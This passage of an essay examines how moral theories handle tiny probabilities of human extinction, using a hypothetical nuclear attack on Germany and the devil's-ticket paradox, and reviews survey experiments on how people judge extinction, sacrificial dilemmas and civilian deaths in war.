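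Debunking Denialism argues that everyone who prioritizes existential risk uses the same reasoning, and compares it to Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Häggström rejects the comparison. The usual objection to the wager is that some other god might punish the believer, and he thinks nothing similar undermines the case for reducing existential risk. He adds that a probability can be unknown without being small. The reviewer replies that one can invent endless scenarios like the one about the German lunatic, and that Pascal also treated the probability of God's existence as unknown.

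Häggström's second point is sound, since a risk of unknown size might be 1 in 10. But the German case has something very like a rival god, because a nuclear attack on Germany could start a wider war. If the attack raised the risk of extinction from other causes by one in a million, it would achieve nothing except 84 million deaths, and it is hard to believe the increase would be smaller. So a president who counts 10^16 future people has an excellent reason not to attack, unless we stipulate that the attack has no side effects.

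Given that stipulation, the president might decide to ignore any probability below some cut-off. This seems sensible for the mugger, but it leads to bad decisions elsewhere. A driver's chance of dying on a short trip is well below one in a million, so a driver who ignored such chances would never wear a seat belt. Which dangers fall below the cut-off also depends on how someone divides them up. If 10,000 lunatics each had a one-in-ten-million chance, a president who ignored each of them would be ignoring a total risk of about 1 in 1,000.

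*On expected utility, part 2* suggests thinking of a small probability as a larger one that applies only if some condition is met. For example, a one in a million threat might consist of a 1 in 1,000 chance that the lunatic's weapon works and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that he manages to use it. A president who learned that the weapon worked would take the remaining chance very seriously. This is a good reason to search hard for the lunatic, but it doesn't show that anything that looks worthwhile at 1 in 1,000 is also worthwhile at one in a million.

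Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to find a principled place to stop. A dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working. She accepts, since the added risk is tiny and she gains nine years. He then offers 100 years at 99.9 per cent of the previous chance, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so she will almost certainly die at once, even though each swap looked like an improvement. To avoid this result, she must refuse some swap, however much longer the new life would be, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

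The president could justify refusing by putting a ceiling on how much value any outcome can have. If he thinks no future could be worth more than 50 trillion present lives, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth at most 50 million lives, and he shouldn't attack. But if the lunatic's chance of success were one in 500,000, removing it could be worth 100 million lives, and he should. The ceiling only raises the probability of extinction at which he should kill a nation.

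A theory without a ceiling also has trouble with infinite populations. Torres points out that some physicists have speculated about escaping into a neighbouring universe, perhaps again and again, so the number of future people could be infinite. Any reduction in the risk of extinction, however small, would then have infinite expected value, and the president could not use expected value to compare one reduction with another.

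Häggström takes a moderate position in his 2025 paper. He wouldn't object to a 10^−30 probability of global catastrophe, because he thinks he runs a greater risk of starting one whenever he crosses a street. He gives the calculation of 8,000 expected deaths very serious weight, but doesn't think it alone settles whether taking the risk is wrong. His position is reasonable, though it gives a president no rule for the cases in between.

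### Adding a constraint

Häggström rejects the attack because it violates a moral constraint, and this reason holds however the dispute about tiny probabilities is settled. A threshold deontologist may also be able to refuse. If she requires 1,000 lives saved for each person killed, the attack falls far short, since on Bostrom's figure it saves 119 expected lives per victim. But if the future could contain 10^52 lives, the ratio is about 10^38 and the attack easily meets the threshold. She has a more secure reason to refuse if she counts only people who would otherwise suffer something terrible, as Moore's distinction between preventing horrors and providing benefits suggests. The attack would then kill about 10,000 people for each expected life saved.

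A constraint on killing doesn't cover cases where the president only lets people die. Suppose he can spend his budget either on a vaccine that will save 84 million people from a plague or on a project that will cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. By Bostrom's figure, the project has 119 times the expected value of the vaccine. Someone who rejects the attack on Germany only because it breaks a constraint has no objection to letting the 84 million die.

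Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments can't use this kind of argument to guide policy, because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even when that demands extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They argue that governments don't need it either, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports doing much more to prevent catastrophes. Such analysis helps a government decide what to spend, but it doesn't settle whether the 84 million would have a just complaint against a president who chose the project.

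### Yudkowsky on trusting the calculation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, accepts much of the consequentialist's reasoning but denies that humans can safely act on it. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he argues that evolution has given people a tendency to sincerely believe they should seize power or break rules for everyone's good, because ancestors who believed this often benefited. Someone who concludes that he must murder innocent people for the greater good should therefore first suspect his own mind. When a philosopher stipulates that the killer knows the murder will save more lives, Yudkowsky replies that no human could know this.

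Suppose that many leaders over the centuries become convinced that they face Häggström's choice, and that all of them attack. Each attack kills 84 million people. An attack saves lives only if the leader is right, in which case it saves an expected 10 billion on Bostrom's figure. If fewer than 1 in 119 of the leaders is right, it would be better for none of them to attack. Governments have often invented threats to justify massacres, so the true share seems likely to be lower than that.

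This reasoning is weaker if the future is larger. With 10^52 future lives at stake, the attacks would be worthwhile even if only one leader in 10^38 was right. But mistaken attacks could also bring extinction closer, and that harm grows with the size of the future just as the benefit does. So the president needs to know whether leaders who act on such convictions make extinction more or less likely overall. A habit of destroying nations on suspicion would surely make it more likely.

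Yudkowsky's argument gives presidents a good reason not to attack, but like Hare's defence of everyday rules, it doesn't refute the underlying principle. He allows that a being without our corrupting tendencies could be right to kill one innocent person to save five. If the head of the CIA reported to such a being, and the attack had no side effects, a consequentialist who counted 10^16 future people would still want the being to attack.

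### Acts that only might break a constraint

An absolutist can reject all these calculations, since the attack would certainly kill innocent people. But small probabilities are a problem for her too, because many ordinary acts *might* kill an innocent person. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith illustrate the problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop him is to shoot him. The absolutist may shoot him in their defence if he is trying to kill them, but not if he is unaware of the danger, because then he is innocent. She doesn't know which is true, so she has to decide how sure of his guilt she must be before she may shoot.

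A ban that covered every such risk would leave her unable to act, like the machine forbidden to take any risk of extinction. So suppose she may shoot when the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5 per cent. Jackson and Smith then add a second skier, who is about to kill another ten people. If each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, the rule permits each shot. But the chance that at least one is innocent is about 8 per cent, so the rule forbids shooting both. It is hard to see why shooting both would be wrong if each shot is permissible, especially when each is needed to save a different group.

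Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that constraints protect individuals. On their view, she should consider how likely each skier is to be innocent rather than add the risks together, so she may shoot both. Courts seem to work this way. A court that convicts only when it is 99 per cent sure will probably punish about ten innocent people for every 1,000 it convicts, yet few people conclude that it should stop after the first few trials. Also on this view, attacking Germany is wrong because each victim has only one chance in 84 million of being the lunatic. But the view doesn't include a precise cut-off, so if the CIA narrowed its search to two men, one of them guilty, the absolutist would have to decide whether a 50 per cent chance of guilt was enough.

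She could try to avoid a cut-off by treating the killing of an innocent person as infinitely bad. But any chance of something infinitely bad is itself infinitely bad in expectation, so almost all acts would be equally bad. The philosopher Alexander Pruss has discussed giving violations a huge but finite negative value. A small risk of killing someone could then be worth taking for a large enough benefit, but killing someone with certainty almost never would be.

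The absolutist needs to set the value of not killing an innocent person high enough to forbid the attack but low enough to permit ordinary rescues. Suppose she counts each innocent person she kills as 1,000 deaths. The attack on Germany then counts as 84 billion deaths and saves an expected 10 billion lives, so she refuses. With 10^52 future lives at stake, though, the attack would save an expected 10^46, and she can refuse only if each victim counts as more than 10^38 deaths. At that value, even a 10^−30 chance of killing one innocent person, a risk Häggström would take every time he crossed a street, is worse than letting 100 million people die. She would have to abandon a rescue of that size if an ambulance might run someone over, and any value low enough to permit the rescue would also permit the attack.

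## What people answer when the stakes are extreme

Many arguments about extreme cases rely on claims about what most people think. Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about nuclear war, and threshold deontologists expect most people to say that Janik may kill the bystander. Psychologists and political scientists have tested several such claims. The experiments below cover extinction, killing a few people to save many, and killing foreign civilians on a huge scale, though none of them tests the trade itself.

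### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put versions of Parfit's comparison to 1,251 British people. The plainest version, which 257 of them saw, listed three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these outcomes in the expected order then said which step was worse, from no deaths to 80 per cent or from 80 per cent to everyone. Only 23 per cent of them chose the step to extinction, which is consistent with Parfit's claim that most people would think the first step worse.

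Other participants saw altered versions. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants were reminded that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and in a fourth they read that survivors' descendants would live in a world without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and, in two versions, with 196 Oxford students. The table gives the percentage who thought the step to extinction was worse.

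| Version | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras die | 44 | 35 | |
| People become sterile | 47 | 29 | |
| People die, with a reminder about the future | 50 | 39 | |
| People die, and any survivors' descendants reach utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 |

Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The figure among them was 86 per cent in the plain version and 95 per cent in the utopian one.

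The researchers conclude that people focus on the victims and overlook the future unless someone mentions it. That may be right, but participants who got the reminder also read that survivors might recover, which the plain version left open. A participant who had assumed that civilization would never return after 6.6 billion deaths would see less difference between the two catastrophes. The reminder would then have changed her beliefs about what would happen, not what she valued. The utopian version also mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so its results don't show whether participants cared about future happiness or humanity's achievements.

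Another possible explanation for the answers about zebras is that people care about humans mainly as individuals and about zebras mainly as a species. If so, those who chose the step to 80 per cent in the human version hadn't overlooked anything. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* describes an experiment that fits this explanation, in which 603 Americans rated how permissible it was to kill or destroy 10 things to save 100 of the same kind. The average rating was 3.28 for humans, 4.70 for dogs and pigs, and 5.83 for paintings and chairs, where higher means more permissible. People seem more willing to treat animals than humans as interchangeable.

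Choosing the step to 80 per cent also doesn't commit anyone to the equivalence view. At today's population, it implies only that any loss from extinction beyond the deaths themselves is less bad than about 5 billion deaths. Many people may believe there is such a loss. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) gave 185 Americans a list of possible reasons why extinction would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die.

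The sterility version comes closest to testing a peaceful extinction. It doubled the British figure, but the American increase was small enough to be due to chance. Contractualists wouldn't count it as a peaceful extinction, because the childlessness is involuntary. A version in which everyone willingly took Glover's pill would be a better test. Coleman and colleagues found that people considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average thought both were bad. Someone who holds the equivalence view can agree, since a painless death still cuts a life short.

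Most people think extinction would be bad. Schubert and colleagues found that 78 per cent of 183 Americans thought so. In the newer surveys, which also offered the answer "neither good nor bad", 66 to 69 per cent of people in two American samples said it would be bad, as did 70 per cent of 143 people in China. Fewer than one in ten in each sample thought extinction would be good.

### Breaking a rule without doing wrong

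Someone facing the trade may feel that destroying a people would break a moral rule and also that she should do it. Nichols and Mallon tested whether people separate these two judgements in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* (2006). In one case, a virus will kill billions of people unless someone pushes a man to his death. Bartels (2008) reports in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* that 68 per cent of participants said pushing him would break a moral rule, but only 24 per cent said it would be wrong, all things considered. At least 44 per cent must therefore have thought it would break a rule but not be wrong, which is close to Thomson's idea that someone can permissibly infringe a right. Some of the 24 per cent might push him anyway because, like Nagel, they think an act can be unavoidable and still wrong.

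Far fewer people approve of pushing the man when it would save only five people from a trolley. Joshua May's *Moral Judgment and Deontology* (2014) reports a study with thousands of participants, in which only 12 per cent thought pushing him was permissible, while 85 per cent thought it permissible to divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. If the figures for five lives and for billions are both roughly right, about 12 per cent of people answer as consequentialists would, at most 24 per cent answer as absolutists would, and the remaining 64 per cent or so change their answer when enough is at stake. These shares are only a rough guide because the two studies used different samples and questions, but threshold deontology seems to describe the majority better than consequentialism or absolutism does.

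### How much the numbers matter

Bartels gave 71 students 14 dilemmas in which harming one person would save a group of either six or 20. He scored their answers from 0 (firmly unwilling to do the harm) to 1 (firmly willing). The average rose from 0.45 with six people at risk to 0.54 with 20. Students also saw some of the dilemmas with a more vivid description of the harm, such as a baby struggling to breathe, and this lowered the average for six people to 0.37. A sentence or two of description therefore changed the average almost as much as 14 extra lives did. Philosophers would state the trade without such a description, and a reader who had to picture how the 10 million would die might be less willing to accept it.

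The differences between dilemmas were larger still. In the one with the baby, villagers are hiding in a cellar from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear it crying, and the only way to keep it quiet is to smother it. With six people at risk, the students' average was 0.53, compared with 0.10 for pushing a man off a footbridge. The cases differ in several ways. For example, the students imagined themselves in the cellar, and the baby will die anyway, as the 10 million will in the trade. The second difference adds to the suspicion that some readers accept the trade because the victims have so little to lose.

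Psychologists had thought that people need mental effort to approve of killing one person to save five, because they have to overcome an emotional reaction against it. *Efficient Kill-Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism* reports that approving of a killing can become effortless when it saves 500, based on experiments that put participants under time pressure or gave them something else to think about. When researchers vary the number killed as well as the number saved, people's answers follow the ratio between the two, not the difference. This is how people would answer if they approved of killing only above a certain ratio of lives saved to lives taken, although different people seem to have different thresholds.

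A ratio rule would also explain a result from Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*. They asked English and Chinese participants how likely they would be to sacrifice one person's life to save five lives, or one person's health to save the health of five. The participants were no more willing to make the sacrifice when only health was at stake. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three small dilemmas of this sort and found the same broad pattern in every country, though its strength varied a good deal.

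Some people hold what psychologists call protected values, things they refuse to trade at any ratio. In an experiment that Bartels describes, opening a dam would save 20 species of fish upstream but kill two species downstream. Some participants would not cause the loss of even one species to save all 20. Their answer has the same structure as refusing to destroy one people to save five others.

Such refusals may depend on how researchers present the choice. Bartels found that when people judged a single policy, their approval of doing harm depended partly on the moral rules they endorsed. When they judged two policies side by side, one that did harm and one that allowed more of it, only the total harm affected their approval. Similarly, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, found that people who considered diverting the trolley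 and pushing the man together tended to reject the principle that it matters whether someone intends a death or only foresees it. The experiments can't settle whether comparing the cases helped people see what matters, as a consequentialist will say, or drew their attention away from the person on the bridge, as a deontologist will say.

### Numbers too large to feel

The psychologist Paul Slovic has long argued that people's concern barely grows as the number of victims does, and calls this "psychic numbing". Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20 per cent. Among participants who first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of a million, the median answer for extinction was 9.5 per cent.

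Even that figure is hard to explain if deaths are what count. At today's population, the certain death of a million people is equivalent to a 1 in 8,300 chance (about 0.012 per cent) of everyone dying. Someone who would make saving a doomed city the highest priority should therefore set the figure for extinction no higher than that, but the median was almost 800 times as high. Thinking about the city first also didn't change how participants wanted to divide resources between extinction and other problems, such as healthcare and homelessness. The researchers gave some of another 568 Americans a short course in calculating expected value, but that didn't change the division either, so Häggström's president would have trouble persuading such people with arithmetic.

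The same surveys show that answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, 63 per cent agreed. When another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, just below law and order.

This insensitivity to numbers is more alarming when the question is whether to kill. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which the United States faced a choice like the one it faced in 1945. According to Stanford News (2017), 60 per cent would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. About the same share supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, according to Sagan, as reported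 in The Harvard Crimson (2017).

In the larger strike, 100 civilians die for each soldier saved, compared with five in the smaller one. A threshold deontologist who counted lives equally could not approve of either strike, because both kill more people than they save. Some respondents may have assumed that an invasion would kill many Iranians too, but it seems more likely that most gave much greater weight to American lives. Sagan concludes that the American public's support for sparing civilians is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war". The Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes the researchers' warning that public opinion probably wouldn't do much to restrain a president considering a nuclear attack. This strengthens Hare's case for teaching such bans without exceptions.

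### What a majority can settle

The popularity of a moral judgement in these surveys doesn't settle whether it is true. Sixty per cent approval doesn't make it right to kill 2 million Iranians. Likewise, Parfit could be right about extinction even though only about a quarter of British participants agreed with him. The high rate of agreement among people devoted to preventing extinction doesn't show that he was right, because people who agree with him are more likely to choose that cause.

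Answers to imaginary cases are also uncertain evidence of what people value. Some may approve of a killing because they care about the people it saves, and others because killing doesn't trouble them much. A contributor to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* points out that antisocial traits such as psychopathy predict greater acceptance of sacrificing one person for others. The British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour* (2018) also casts doubt on whether people do what they say they would. That second doubt matters more to anyone trying to predict what a president would do than to a philosopher asking what someone should do.

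Surveys can still test arguments that rely on claims about what most people think. Joshua May notes that moral conclusions don't follow directly from facts about what people believe, but that ethical theories often make assumptions researchers can check. One is that ordinary people think it worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect. Anscombe's ban on murder partly depends on this distinction. In one experiment, 62 per cent approved of diverting a trolley when the death was a side effect, compared with 48 per cent when the victim's body was needed to stop it. But other researchers who used similar cases found little or no difference. An absolutist may still be right about the distinction, but she can't assume that common sense supports it.

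Readers can also use the experiments to test their own answers to the trade, by asking whether they would still accept it if they had just read a description of the killing, or still refuse it if they had first considered the lottery. If their answer would change, they have reason to be less confident in it, though this doesn't show which answer to keep. Rawls's method relies on people's most considered judgements, and a quick reply to a questionnaire may not be one of them. Readers may also find, after long thought, that their answer stays the same and most people disagree with them.
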